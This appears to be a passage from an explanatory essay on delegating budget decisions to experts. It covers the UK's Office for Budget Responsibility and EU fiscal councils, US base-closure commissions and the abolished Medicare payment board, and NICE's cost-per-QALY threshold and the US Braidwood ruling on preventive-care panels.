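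A small change in a forecast can lead to painful changes in policy. In October 2024 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was on course to meet her main target, a surplus on day-to-day spending in 2029–30, with £9.9 billion to spare. By March 2025 the OBR expected her to miss it by £4.1 billion without new measures. A change of £14 billion is well within the usual error of a forecast made five years ahead, but to meet the target she announced cuts, including to disability and health benefits, that restored the margin to exactly £9.9 billion. In July, Labour MPs rebelled and forced the government to abandon much of the saving from benefits.

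On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, chancellor under Liz Truss, announced about £45 billion a year of tax cuts without an OBR forecast. The OBR had given him a draft on his first day in office and offered to update it for his plans, but he didn't ask for the update. He could go ahead without a forecast because he called the announcement a "fiscal event" and not a budget. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and the price of government bonds fell so fast that the Bank of England stepped in to buy them. Truss dismissed Kwarteng three weeks later, his successor reversed most of the tax cuts, and Truss resigned.

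Investors were probably reacting partly to the government's sidelining of the OBR, which many people blamed for the fall in bond prices. They also disliked the size of the tax cuts, for which the government had identified no funding. Pension funds pushed prices down further because they had to sell bonds quickly to meet demands for cash. Researchers at the Bank of England later attributed at least half of the fall to these forced sales.

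The Budget Responsibility Act 2024 closed the gap that Kwarteng had used. Before ministers announce tax or spending measures worth at least 1% of national income in any year, the Treasury must ask the OBR for a forecast. If it doesn't, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee of MPs and produce a forecast as soon as it can. Temporary measures in an emergency are exempt. The chancellor may still go ahead with the measures if the forecast is bad.

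On 26 November 2025, the OBR accidentally released its forecast online about 40 minutes before Reeves began her budget speech. The forecast contained the main measures in the budget. Its web address was easy to guess, and errors in the website's setup had left the file unprotected. Investigators called the early release the worst failure in the OBR's 15-year history, and its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December.

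Reeves had already announced a more important change in the same budget. The OBR would assess her targets only once a year, although it would continue to publish two forecasts. This makes it less likely that a small revision in spring will force a hurried cut, but it also means the forecasters' judgment has consequences less often. In November the OBR also lowered its forecast for productivity growth from 1.3% a year to 1.0%, after more than a decade of repeatedly predicting a recovery that didn't come. An independent forecaster has less reason than a chancellor to be optimistic, but it can still make the same mistake year after year.

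### Fiscal councils in the European Union

Independent bodies such as the OBR are called fiscal councils. Since 2013, EU law has required countries that use the euro to base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. In most of these countries, the finance ministry still writes the forecast and a council decides whether to endorse it. A treaty signed in 2012 also led governments to accept a comply-or-explain rule, familiar from British company regulation. If a council finds that the government has strayed from its budget target or isn't correcting course, the government must follow that assessment or publicly explain why it won't.

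Italy tested the endorsement rule in October 2018. A new coalition wanted to increase spending and forecast growth of 1.5% for 2019. Italy's council, the Parliamentary Budget Office, refused to endorse the forecast because it was too optimistic. The finance minister defended the forecast before Parliament and kept it. In December, after the European Commission had threatened disciplinary action and Italy's borrowing costs had risen, the government cut the forecast to 1.0%. Growth turned out even lower. The government gave way only under pressure from the Commission and investors. They could cite the council's refusal, but it is hard to tell how much that helped.

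A 2024 reform extended the requirement to have an independent fiscal institution to every EU country and gave governments two months to comply with its assessments or explain themselves. Countries had until the end of 2025 to write this into national law. The reform also replaced much of the old system of annual targets with plans that limit the growth of government spending over four to seven years. An institution's opinion on the forecasts behind these plans is optional until 2032, and compulsory after that only if the institution has the capacity to give one. The European Commission does the main calculations for the plans, so the national institutions have gained a stronger legal position but have little control over the most important number.

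### Whether councils change forecasts and budgets

Governments tend to be too optimistic when they make their own forecasts. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), by the economist Jeffrey Frankel, compared forecasts with results in 33 countries. Governments overestimated their budget balance by an average of 0.2% of national income one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (2013), by Frankel and Jesse Schreger, found that euro countries were especially optimistic when their deficits exceeded the EU's limit of 3% of national income, and kept forecasting a rapid improvement that didn't happen. A rule that depends on a forecast therefore gives governments a reason to distort it. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent institution supplied the forecasts.

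Later studies found similar results. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues, 2019) found that EU countries with fiscal councils had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and complied more often with fiscal rules. *When and Why Do Countries Break Their National Fiscal Rules?* (Wolf Heinrich Reuter, 2019) studied 51 rules in 20 EU countries between 1995 and 2015. Governments complied only about half the time, but they were more likely to comply when an independent body monitored the rule.

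The evidence that councils improve the budget itself is weaker. The International Monetary Fund's *The Functions and Impact of Fiscal Councils* (2013) covered 58 countries from 1990 to 2011. Having a council was not, on its own, clearly associated with a stronger budget balance. Countries had stronger balances if their council was legally independent, had a role in monitoring fiscal rules and had a strong presence in the media.

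It is hard to know whether those features caused the better results. A country whose voters and politicians dislike debt may be more willing to create a strong council, and would probably have borrowed less even without one. Researchers can allow for lasting differences between countries by comparing each country with its own past, but this doesn't solve the problem if attitudes change. A debt crisis, for instance, may lead a government both to cut its deficit and to set up a council, and the council will then appear to have caused the cut.

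The EU's 2013 requirement helps a little, because it made some governments create councils they might not have chosen. But it took effect while these countries were recovering from a debt crisis and the Commission was watching their budgets more closely, and either change could have improved compliance. The finding on forecasts is more convincing than the one on deficits, because a council that writes or checks a forecast affects it directly, while a deficit also depends on recessions, interest rates and what voters will accept.

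Compliance rates are also an imperfect measure of restraint, because a government can comply by adopting an easier rule. British chancellors have replaced their fiscal targets several times since 2010, often when they were about to miss the old ones, and the OBR then had to judge the government against the new targets.

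## Packages that take effect unless Congress blocks them: base closures and Medicare cuts

Congress had a series of independent commissions choose which military bases to close, whereas the forecasters who score bills never choose what spending to cut. The commissions' lists led to the closure of about 120 major bases. In 2010 Congress created a similar board to restrain spending on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. The board never had any members, and Congress abolished it in 2018.

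### Why ordinary votes kept bases open

The Pentagon had been closing bases left over from the Second World War, and Congress passed its 1977 law on base closures partly because members suspected presidents of using closures to reward and punish them. Richard Armey, a Republican congressman, complained that administrations of both parties had used closures "as political leverage", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*. The law required long studies of each major closure and made the defense secretary include the closure in the annual budget request.

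Even after the studies were finished, Congress could block a closure through ordinary legislation. Two members with threatened bases could agree to protect both, then recruit others until they had a majority. The Pentagon closed no major bases between 1977 and 1988. In 1990 the country had about 3,800 bases, which most analysts thought was too many.

Several bills to loosen the 1977 law failed. The bill that passed, in October 1988, let a commission choose which bases to close and allowed Congress to reject the list only as a whole, so members could no longer trade votes to save particular bases.

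### From the Pentagon's list to closure

Frank Carlucci, the defense secretary, appointed the 12 members of the first commission, which wrote its own list. Congress let the list stand, though some of its members complained that the choices were partisan. In early 1990 Carlucci's successor, Dick Cheney, proposed more closures without a commission. Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, rejected them, saying too many were in Democratic districts.

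A second law, passed in November 1990, set out a longer process known as Base Realignment and Closure, or BRAC. Congress used it for the rounds of 1991, 1993 and 1995 and, with some changes, for 2005:

1. *The Pentagon's list.* The defense secretary proposes closures and "realignments", which move units or work from one base to another. The choices must follow published criteria, with military value first, and a forecast of the forces the country will need.
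2. *The commission.* The president appoints its eight members (nine in 2005) with the Senate's consent, and is supposed to consult both parties' leaders in Congress about six of them. The commission holds public hearings and visits bases. It can change the list where the secretary has departed substantially from the criteria or the forecast.
3. *The president.* He approves the whole list or sends it back with reasons. If he also rejects the revised list, the round ends.
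4. *Congress.* It has 45 days, not counting long recesses, to pass a joint resolution rejecting the whole list.
5. *Closure.* If Congress doesn't pass the resolution, the secretary must begin within two years and finish within six.

Opponents of a base closure list could easily get a vote on rejecting it. A committee had 20 days to consider a resolution of disapproval, after which any member could call it up, and each chamber then voted after at most two hours of debate. The Congressional Research Service's *“Fast Track” Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015) points out that winning this vote would probably not have been enough, because the president had just approved the list and could veto the resolution. Opponents would then have needed two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

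Opponents of base closures also failed in court. Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania sued to save the Philadelphia naval shipyard and argued the case himself. His side claimed the commission had used improper criteria and held closed meetings with the Navy. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the case because the final decision was the president's and the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't cover him. Justice David Souter added that Congress had meant to "bind its hands from untying a package" and had not intended to let judges untie it. The ruling closed off lawsuits, which had been one of the main ways to delay closures under the 1977 law.

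### What the five rounds did

Neither chamber ever passed a resolution against a list, and no president sent one back. EPA's *Comparing BRAC Rounds* (2013) gives the closures, costs and savings for the first four rounds, and GAO's *Military Base Realignments and Closures* (2012) gives the costs and savings for the fifth. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.)

| Round | Major bases closed | Vote on rejecting the list | One-time cost | Savings per year |
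|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | House, 43–381 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1991 | 26 | House, 60–364 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| 1993 | 28 | Senate, 12–83 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| 1995 | 27 | House, 75–343 | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| 2005 | 22–25 | House, 85–324 | 35.1 | 3.8 |

*Costs and savings are official estimates in billions of dollars. Sources count the 2005 closures differently.*

The commissions mostly made limited changes to the Pentagon's proposals. In 1991 the commission largely accepted Cheney's list but spared four bases and kept parts of two others. One of the four, Fort McClellan in Alabama, was on the closure list again in 1995 and stayed on it. In 1993 the commission considered 70 additional bases but made few changes. The 1995 commission was bolder. The Air Force wanted to keep all five of its repair depots and give each less work, but the commission voted to close two of them, in California and Texas. In 2005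 the commission backed 86% of the Pentagon's 190 proposals, according to Government Executive's *House paves way for enactment of BRAC proposals* (2005).

Schwalbe's *A Statistical Analysis of the House of Representatives Vote on Base Closures* found that most House members with a major base on the closure list voted to let the list stand. In the votes of 1989, 1991 and 1995, between 58% and 63% of these members did so, compared with 83% to 91% of the others. Members who knew that the list would survive could have voted against it to please constituents, so self-interest alone would predict less support. Voters seem to have blamed the process more than their representatives. Schwalbe found only three members who voted against a list that closed a base in their district and then lost their seats, all after the 1991 round.

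The process did not end suspicion of party bias. By Schwalbe's count, 17 of the 24 districts that lost a major base in 1991 had Democratic representatives. Democrats held about 61% of House seats at the time, so an even-handed list would have included about 15 of their districts, and a difference of two could easily be chance. But Democrats noticed the imbalance. Patricia Schroeder, a Democrat from Colorado, counted 19 Democratic districts for 21 major bases. Among members who had no base on the list, Democrats were about twice as likely as Republicans to vote against it.

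The most damaging suspicion fell on President Clinton. California's two senators urged him to reject the 1995 list. He approved it, but planned to keep much of the work at the two depots marked for closure by giving it to private contractors. Republicans saw this as a favour to two large states before the 1996 election, and Congress did not authorise another round until late 2001. Clinton could get round the all-or-nothing rule because it restricted what he could do to the list but not how he carried it out.

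### Savings and the cost of the 2005 round

The Pentagon has claimed that the five rounds together save $12 billion a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025), GAO concluded in 2022 that the estimates behind such claims were probably out of date, and the Pentagon admitted that it lacked complete records. GAO's *Military Bases* (1997) found that savings from the early rounds looked substantial but came more slowly than expected, because closing and cleaning up bases was expensive. The Pentagon also raised less from land sales than it had hoped. By 1994 it had cut its forecast from $4.1 billion to $1.2 billion, mainly because it kept most of the property or gave it to other public bodies.

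Some closures were less complete than the lists suggested. In 1994 the group Business Executives for National Security claimed that 26 of 67 major bases due to close had reopened or never closed. For example, the Navy had moved into Carswell, in Texas, after the Air Force left. The Pentagon replied that the move had let the Navy close stations in Detroit, Memphis and Dallas.

The earlier rounds aimed to shrink the military after the Cold War. By 2005 the United States was at war in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Donald Rumsfeld's Pentagon wanted to use that year's round to reorganise its forces and get the Army, Navy and Air Force to share facilities. Many of the commission's 182 recommendations therefore required new buildings. The commission expected the round to cost $21 billion, but by 2011 the estimate had reached $35.1 billion. Construction costs rose by 86%, mostly because the Pentagon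 added projects after work had begun, while prices in general rose by about 14%. The cost of moving the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images, rose from $1.1 billion to $2.6 billion.

The rough payback time, which is the one-time cost divided by the yearly savings, was about three years for the first four rounds together. For the 2005 round, the commission's figures implied five years, but by 2011 the payback time had risen to more than nine. The round's expected gain over 20 years, with later savings discounted, fell from $35.6 billion to $9.9 billion. GAO expected 75 of the 182 recommendations to lose money.

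The process made this easier because, once the 45 days had passed, the Pentagon had a legal duty to carry out the list, and the law set no limit on what it could spend doing so. The Congressional Research Service's account of the round's legacy quotes Lucian Niemeyer, a Pentagon official who later oversaw bases, telling senators that the law had limited Congress's ability to control the costs and that the department had deliberately used the round to renew its buildings. GAO's *Military Bases* (2018) found that the Pentagon had generally not measured whether the round achieved its goals. The Pentagon spent $27.7 million on a landing field in Florida for a squadron of F-35 jets after deciding to station the squadron elsewhere.

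### Why no round has followed

The Pentagon asked for another round of base closures in every budget request from 2012 to 2017, and Congress refused each time. The cost of the 2005 round made members sceptical of promised savings. They also doubted that the Pentagon knew how much excess space it had. The Pentagon estimated that about a fifth of its infrastructure was excess, but GAO criticised it for measuring this against a 1989 baseline.

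Later reports made the case for closures look weaker. In 2020 the Pentagon found that the Army and Air Force had some spare capacity but the Navy and Marine Corps mostly had shortages. Much of the spare space was hard to use. If each of 14 headquarters buildings on a base is 20% empty, the base has nearly three buildings' worth of spare space but no room for another headquarters. In 2025 the Army reported an excess of about two million square feet in some places and a shortage of about two million in others.

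The Pentagon has not asked for a closure commission since 2017. In August 2026 it instead asked Congress for authority to sell property itself and lease back what it still needs for up to 50 years. Congress would get at least 14 days' notice of each sale (Bennet, 2026, *DOW Submits Legislative Proposal to Sell Military Property to Fund Golden Dome*). Members of Congress have gone back to defending individual facilities. Some in the House tried to protect military hospitals and clinics (Kime, 2026, *Draft defense bill would halt cuts, closures of military health facilities*). In October the Pentagon was inviting states to compete for a new base, which would be the first built in the country since the 1980s (Federal News Network, 2026, *Pentagon wants states to bid on the ‘next great American base’*).

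Congress copied the process once, for veterans' hospitals. A 2018 law created a nine-member commission to review the Department of Veterans Affairs' plans for closing, replacing and building medical facilities. The commission would send a list to the president, and once he approved it, Congress would have 45 days to reject it. The department published its proposals in March 2022. In June a bipartisan group of 12 senators, many from rural states that stood to lose facilities, said they would not support confirming the commission's members, and the commission never met. Because the law provided no other way to produce a list, the senators were able to block the process without a vote, let alone a two-thirds majority.

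### A board to cut Medicare spending

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health reform, created the Independent Payment Advisory Board. Its supporters had in mind an older model than base closures. Brookings' *The Independent Payment Advisory Board* (2011) compared the board to the Federal Reserve, which Congress created because it did not trust itself with monetary policy. Peter Orszag, Obama's budget director, thought experts could reduce Medicare's costs by cutting spending on inefficient services.

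The president would appoint 15 full-time members for six-year terms, with the Senate's consent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017) explains how the process was to work each year:

1. *Trigger.* Medicare's chief actuary would project the growth of spending per person, averaged over five years, and compare it with a target. Until 2017 the target was the average of general inflation and medical inflation. From 2018 it was the growth of national income per person plus one percentage point.
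2. *Plan.* If growth exceeded the target, the board had to propose cuts that met a savings goal the actuary set.
3. *Default.* The health secretary had to put the plan into effect from 15 August unless Congress replaced it first.

If the board failed to produce a plan, the secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, had to write one. So even if the Senate had refused to confirm any board members, as it later did with the veterans' commission, that would not have stopped the cuts.

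The law forbade the board to ration care, raise premiums or patients' charges, restrict benefits or change who qualified. In the early years, another clause protected hospitals and some other providers, so the board could mainly cut what Medicare paid to doctors, drug plans and private insurers. The Congressional Budget Office expected initial savings of $15.5 billion from 2015 to 2019, or 0.4% of Medicare spending.

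Congress had two special ways to stop a plan. It could pass its own law that saved at least as much, though the Senate could accept smaller savings with a three-fifths majority. It could also pass a resolution ending the automatic process. That resolution had to use the exact wording the law prescribed, be introduced by 1 February 2017, and win three-fifths of each chamber. Members introduced three such resolutions in time, but none passed.

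Congress could get around these restrictions. The law could not stop a later Congress from repealing the board through ordinary legislation. Each chamber also controls its own procedures, and the House voted at the start of each new Congress from 2013 to 2017 not to apply the board's special rules.

| | Base closures | Medicare board |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the first draft | The Pentagon | The board, or the health secretary |
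| How long the process lasts | One round or a fixed series | Every year, with no end date |
| What Congress can do | Reject the whole list | Replace the plan with equal savings |
| If nobody appoints members | No list | The secretary writes the plan |

As the laws were written, the Medicare board had more force than the base commissions in every row of the table except the first. Congress could reject base closures without finding the savings elsewhere, but it could not simply reject a Medicare plan.

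### How the board ended

The actuary never triggered the process but came close in 2016, when the yearly figures behind the decision gave average growth of 2.2% and a target of 2.3%. Medicare's trustees expected growth to pass the target in 2017, but spending slowed and medical prices rose faster, leaving growth at 2.2% and the target at 2.9%. The actuary then expected the first trigger in 2021.

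Obama never nominated anyone to the Medicare board. Republican leaders refused to suggest members, and Congress cut the board's funding. A doctor who feared lower fees sued, arguing that Congress had given away its power to make laws. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because the cuts might never happen, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2015.

In November 2017 the House voted 307 to 111 to abolish the board. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that this would add $17.5 billion to Medicare spending between 2022 and 2027. It called the process a "one-sided bet" because the board could cut spending but never raise it. If there were a one-in-five chance of a $10 billion cut in some year, repeal would cost $2 billion on average, even though the cut would probably never happen. The repeal passed on 9 February 2018 as part of a large budget deal, by 71 to 28 in the Senate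 and 240 to 186 in the House. Spatz, in *Health Affairs*, attributed the repeal to a belief in both parties that Congress shouldn't delegate its power over Medicare, reinforced by "a massive political force".

### Why the outcomes were so different

Slow growth in Medicare spending is enough to explain why the board never cut anything. The Congressional Research Service also gives it as the reason nobody joined the board, since there was no work to do. But slow growth doesn't explain why 307 members of the House voted for repeal when the actuary expected the process to begin within four years. If they had wanted the board as a safeguard, they could have left it in place with almost no downside. Slow growth probably made repeal easier, because there was no savings plan for Congress to cancel.

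Many opponents objected to unelected officials deciding on health care. Oberlander (2017), in *Technocratic Dreams, Political Realities*, notes that Republicans called the board a "death panel" and some Democrats who supported the health reform were also wary of giving up Congress's powers. The Mercatus Center's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board* called it an "unaccountable technocratic body". The law banned rationing, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Independent Payment Advisory Board Will Help Reduce Health Costs* denied that the board would limit patients' access to care. But the fear of rationing had some basis, because low fees can lead doctors to stop taking Medicare patients.

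Opponents of the base closure laws also accused Congress of abandoning its constitutional duties, but Congress passed the laws anyway. The objection to unelected experts therefore can't alone explain the difference, although it may carry more weight when the subject is medical treatment. The base lists also began with a cabinet member and needed the president's approval, which gave voters an elected official to blame.

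The people who stood to lose from Medicare cuts were far better organised than those who stood to lose from base closures. A base closure list hurt a few places badly, and once the Pentagon and the commission had named them, everyone else knew they were safe. In 1991 only 24 of the 435 House districts lost a major base, and some of the others gained units that had to move. A cut in doctors' fees, by contrast, affects every district. *Failure to Launch* (Cost and Herzberg, 2017) reports that the health industry spent $100 million on congressional elections and $500 million on lobbying in 2016.

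Cost and Herzberg also argue that the board would have had to overrule Congress's short-term interests repeatedly, whereas a base closure commission did so once and then its authority expired. Another part of Medicare supports their argument. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that automatically cut doctors' fees when spending grew too fast. The formula cut fees by 4.8% in 2002. Congress then repeatedly passed laws postponing further cuts, which accumulated until doctors faced a reduction of more than 20%, and in 2015 Congress abolished the formula. The formula involved no unelected board, and both parties had voted for the 1997 law, so neither an unelected board nor one-party support can explain why it failed. It did resemble the later board in calling for repeated cuts that hurt organised groups.

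Repetition alone is a less convincing explanation. Congress accepted three base closure lists in five years, whereas the veterans' commission failed before producing one. Closing veterans' hospitals would also have hurt scattered towns, much as closing bases did, so the presence of organised losers does not fully explain that failure either.

An explanation that better fits the veterans' commission and the refusals since 2012 is that these processes work when Congress already agrees on the goal. In 1990 most members accepted that the country had too many bases and disagreed only about which to close. By 2012 many doubted that it still had too many, and the process included no means of persuading them. Senators who had voted to review veterans' hospitals changed their minds when they saw which ones the department wanted to close. The agreement over bases outlasted a change of majority. A Democratic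 Congress had passed the base-closure law, and the House upheld the 1995 list by a wide margin after Republicans took control that year.

There was no such agreement on Medicare. Both parties wanted to control its costs, but many Republicans wanted to give patients a fixed sum towards private insurance, and the board could not propose this or ask patients to pay more. Cost and Herzberg, writing for the free-market Mercatus Center, see these limits as a bias towards the Democrats' approach. No Republican voted for the final 2010 law, and the party won the House eight months after Obama signed it.

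The need for a special process was also less obvious for Medicare than for base closures. Oberlander thinks the board's supporters were wrong to blame high Medicare spending on Congress's failure to act. Congress had gone a decade without closing a major base, but it had voted to cut Medicare's payments to hospitals and other providers in 1997, and did so again in the law that created the board.

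## Medical recommendations that oblige health services and insurers to pay

Congress designed the Medicare board to cut health spending. Some other expert panels can raise it, because a law obliges a health service or an insurer to pay for whatever they recommend. Governments in England and the United States have recently gained more control over such advice without removing its legal force.

### From an appraisal to a duty to pay

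The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has assessed drugs and other treatments for England's National Health Service (NHS) since 1999. Ministers choose which treatments it appraises, and independent committees study the evidence and hear from patients and doctors. If a committee recommends funding a treatment, health bodies "must comply", normally within three months, under *The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Constitution and Functions)* (2013). They have to pay from their existing budgets. These regulations also forbid ministers to direct the substance of a recommendation.

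Health managers cannot lawfully refuse to pay for a medicine that NICE recommends, even if they would rather spend the money on nurses. NICE (2025) reported that it recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, or about 70 a year. Manufacturers can improve their chances of a recommendation by offering a confidential discount during the appraisal.

NICE can give the health service more time to provide a treatment if it lacks the staff, training or facilities, or if the treatment isn't yet available in England. The law doesn't list cost as a reason for delay, but NHS England, the service's national body, may request one for any treatment that would cost more than £40 million in any of its first three years. NICE had agreed to only four delays, according to its *Funding Variation Process Update* (2026). The shortest was two months, for a hepatitis C drug, and the longest was twelve years, for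 the weight-loss injection tirzepatide. About 3.4 million people qualified for the injection, far more than existing obesity services could treat. Delays don't help with the combined cost of dozens of less expensive treatments.

### How NICE measures value

NICE judges value for money by the cost of each extra *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), a measure that combines the length and quality of life. A year in full health counts as 1, a year at half that quality counts as 0.5, and death counts as 0. A drug that raises a patient's quality of life from 0.5 to 0.7 for four years adds 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 QALYs. If it costs £26,400 more than the current treatment, each extra QALY costs

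£26,400 / 0.8 = £33,000.

For more than twenty years, NICE's standard range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, so this drug would normally have failed. In 2026 the range rose to £25,000 to £35,000, and the drug now falls inside it. Neither range is a strict limit, since committees can accept a higher cost for severe diseases. For treatments of very rare diseases, NICE uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000.

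Manufacturers know the range when they set their prices, so it also limits what they can charge. A drug that adds 0.8 QALYs could cost £24,000 more than current treatment at the top of the old range, and can cost £28,000 more at the top of the new one. A company that would have accepted the lower price can now ask for the higher one, as Romer and Rosenthal's model would predict. The NHS would then pay £4,000 more per patient for the same benefit.

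### What the money would have bought

A health body that has to spend £26,400 on this drug has that much less for everything else. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* lists several economists' estimates of how much health such money would otherwise produce. In one of these, the health economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that the NHS produced an extra QALY for £12,936 in 2007–08. At that rate, £26,400 would buy about two QALYs elsewhere in the health service. Spending it on the drug, which gives its patients 0.8 QALYs, therefore causes a net loss of about 1.2. The same researchers had earlier put the figure for that year at £18,317, but even then other patients would lose 1.4 QALYs, more than the drug provides.

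A study in the *Lancet* applied this reasoning to two decades of recommendations. Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Population-health impact of new drugs*, looked at 183 new drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020, in 339 separate appraisals. They took the extra cost and extra QALYs per patient mainly from NICE's own documents, and estimated the number of patients from sales data. By their estimate, 19.8 million patients received the drugs and gained 3.75 million QALYs, at an extra cost of £75.1 billion. They assumed that the NHS could otherwise have produced a QALY for every £15,000, a figure the health department itself uses:

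£75.1 billion / £15,000 ≈ 5 million QALYs.

On these figures, the recommendations reduced the population's health by about 1.25 million years of full health (QALYs). Cancer drugs accounted for a loss of 0.87 million QALYs, while drugs for infections produced a gain. In 69% of the appraisals, other patients lost more health than the drug's patients gained.

The total depends heavily on the assumption that care elsewhere costs £15,000 per QALY. If it cost about £20,000, the average for the drugs in the study, the gains and losses would almost cancel out.

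| Assumed cost of a QALY elsewhere in the NHS | QALYs lost to fund the example drug | QALYs lost to fund the drugs in the study |
|---|---|---|
| £13,000 | 2.0 | 5.8 million |
| £15,000 | 1.8 | 5.0 million |
| £20,000 | 1.3 | 3.8 million |
| £30,000 | 0.9 | 2.5 million |

*The example drug adds 0.8 QALYs, and the drugs in the study added 3.75 million.*

The economist Chris Sampson works at the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation that the drug industry's trade body founded. In *There is no evidence that NICE approvals cause harm* (2025), he objected that Naci and colleagues observed what NICE approved and what doctors prescribed, but not the NHS cutting anything to pay for the drugs. The £15,000 comes from differences in total spending between areas, which may not show what happens after NICE approves a drug. Sampson admitted that he couldn't disprove the study's claim.

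Claxton, Lomas and colleagues, in *Sampson and Cookson's commentary*, had answered a similar criticism of their own estimates by arguing that the duty to fund makes the estimates relevant. The NHS has no separate budget for medicines, except for some cancer drugs, so a recommendation leaves local managers with less money for other care, just as a budget cut would. Even if the government gave the NHS more money for new drugs, that money could have paid for something else.

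The regulations require health bodies to pay from their existing funds, which supports Claxton and colleagues. But managers under pressure may cut waste before good care, and then patients would lose less than the estimates imply. So it is fairly safe to conclude that the duty displaces other care, but the figure of 1.25 million is much less certain.

### Ministers take control of the threshold

On 1 December 2025 the British government announced that NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold range would rise as part of a trade deal with the United States. In return, British drug exports would enter the US tariff-free for at least three years, as OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* explains. The government also promised to raise spending on innovative medicines from about 0.3% of national income to 0.6% over ten years, according to health minister Merron (2026) in *Drugs*.

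Ministers had no legal power to set the range when they made this promise. Eight days later, the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) began a consultation on giving them that power. The consultation received 203 responses. Many objected to political interference, and 76% opposed a plan to let NICE make the resulting changes to its procedures without consulting anyone. In *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), DHSC acknowledged these concerns but went ahead with both proposals.

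The new power did not need a vote in Parliament because regulations of this type have default force, meaning they stand unless one of the two Houses blocks them in time. UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026) records that the regulations took effect on 24 March, and that a joint committee of both Houses thought they made "unusual or unexpected use" of the law they were made under. Members tabled motions to stop them, but the motions lapsed when the parliamentary session ended.

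The government argued that the range determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, and that elected leaders should make that decision. Its original proposal, DHSC's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2025), added that ministers could consider economic growth and industrial policy, which are outside NICE's remit. Samantha Roberts, NICE's chief executive, agreed that in a tax-funded service the government should decide how much to spend on health. Ministers are still not allowed to tell NICE what to conclude about a particular drug.

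Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) replied in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* that the range should reflect how much health the NHS loses elsewhere when it pays for a drug. They think this should be measured, and they cite estimates of about £13,000. If a trade negotiation sets the number instead, they see little point in calculating a drug's costs and benefits so carefully.

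An elected government may reasonably decide that tariff-free exports are worth some loss of health, and no economist can make that choice for it. But ministers need an estimate of the loss to choose well, and Pharmacy Business reported that a House of Lords committee asked why they had published no detailed impact assessment. Roberts's argument about the level of spending also applies less well than it seems to. Pharmaphorum's *Fears US drug pricing deal will weigh heavy on the NHS* reports that the science minister confirmed the money would come out of the health department's budget. A higher range on its own therefore moves money from other care to drugs without increasing the country's health spending.

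The deal may affect more than the range. The science department, DSIT (2026), told MPs that the deal also committed the government to a new way of scoring patients' quality of life. NICE had welcomed that change, but the health department argued for the new power on the grounds that NICE would remain free to choose such methods itself.

By July 2026 NICE had approved nine additional medicines under the new range, according to *Correspondence from DHSC SoS on UK-US Phama Deal 14.07.26* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of a letter from the health secretary. He put the deal's cost in England at about £1 billion over the current spending period. According to BMJ Group, an analysis in the *BMJ* estimated that, unless the government provides more money, the deal would divert around £45 billion from other care by 2036 and could cause 229,000 deaths. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause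 229,000 excess deaths?* points out that this estimate is subject to all the uncertainty about what NHS money achieves elsewhere.

The drug industry's trade body estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher range (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Those patients will know which drug helped them, but someone who waits longer for a scan will probably never connect the delay with the trade deal, so the people who lose have little chance to organise. In September the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, to examine whether the deal was good value (Bone, 2026, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*).

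On the minimum wage, too, ministers stopped arguing with the experts' conclusions and chose the target that the experts had to meet.

### The American panels and the Braidwood case

The 2010 US health reform that created the Medicare board also requires most private health plans to cover certain preventive care without charging patients. Two expert panels decide much of what that care includes. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which has 16 volunteer members, grades services such as cancer screening, and insurers must cover any service graded A or B. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines. Both panels had existed for decades before the law required insurers to follow their advice.

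In 2019 the task force gave an A grade to drugs that prevent HIV infection. Braidwood Management, a Christian-owned company in Texas, objected on religious grounds to paying for them through its employees' health plan. It also challenged how the task force's members were appointed, which put all the task force's recommendations since 2010 at risk. The Constitution requires the president to appoint the most senior officials with the Senate's consent, and the members had not been appointed that way. Braidwood argued that they needed to be, because they could impose costs on the whole country and nobody supervised them. The statute seemed to support this argument, since it says the members and their recommendations shall be "independent". A federal appeals court agreed with Braidwood in 2024.

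The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (June 2025). Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, held that the members are lower-ranking officers whom the health secretary may appoint, because the secretary controls them in two ways:

- He can dismiss any member at any time, for any reason.
- He can review a recommendation and block it before it takes effect, since insurers have at least a year before they must start paying.

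Kavanaugh read "independent" as requiring members to use their own judgment, but not as exempting their recommendations from the secretary's review. The three dissenters thought Congress had meant the task force to be independent and had never given the secretary the power to appoint its members.

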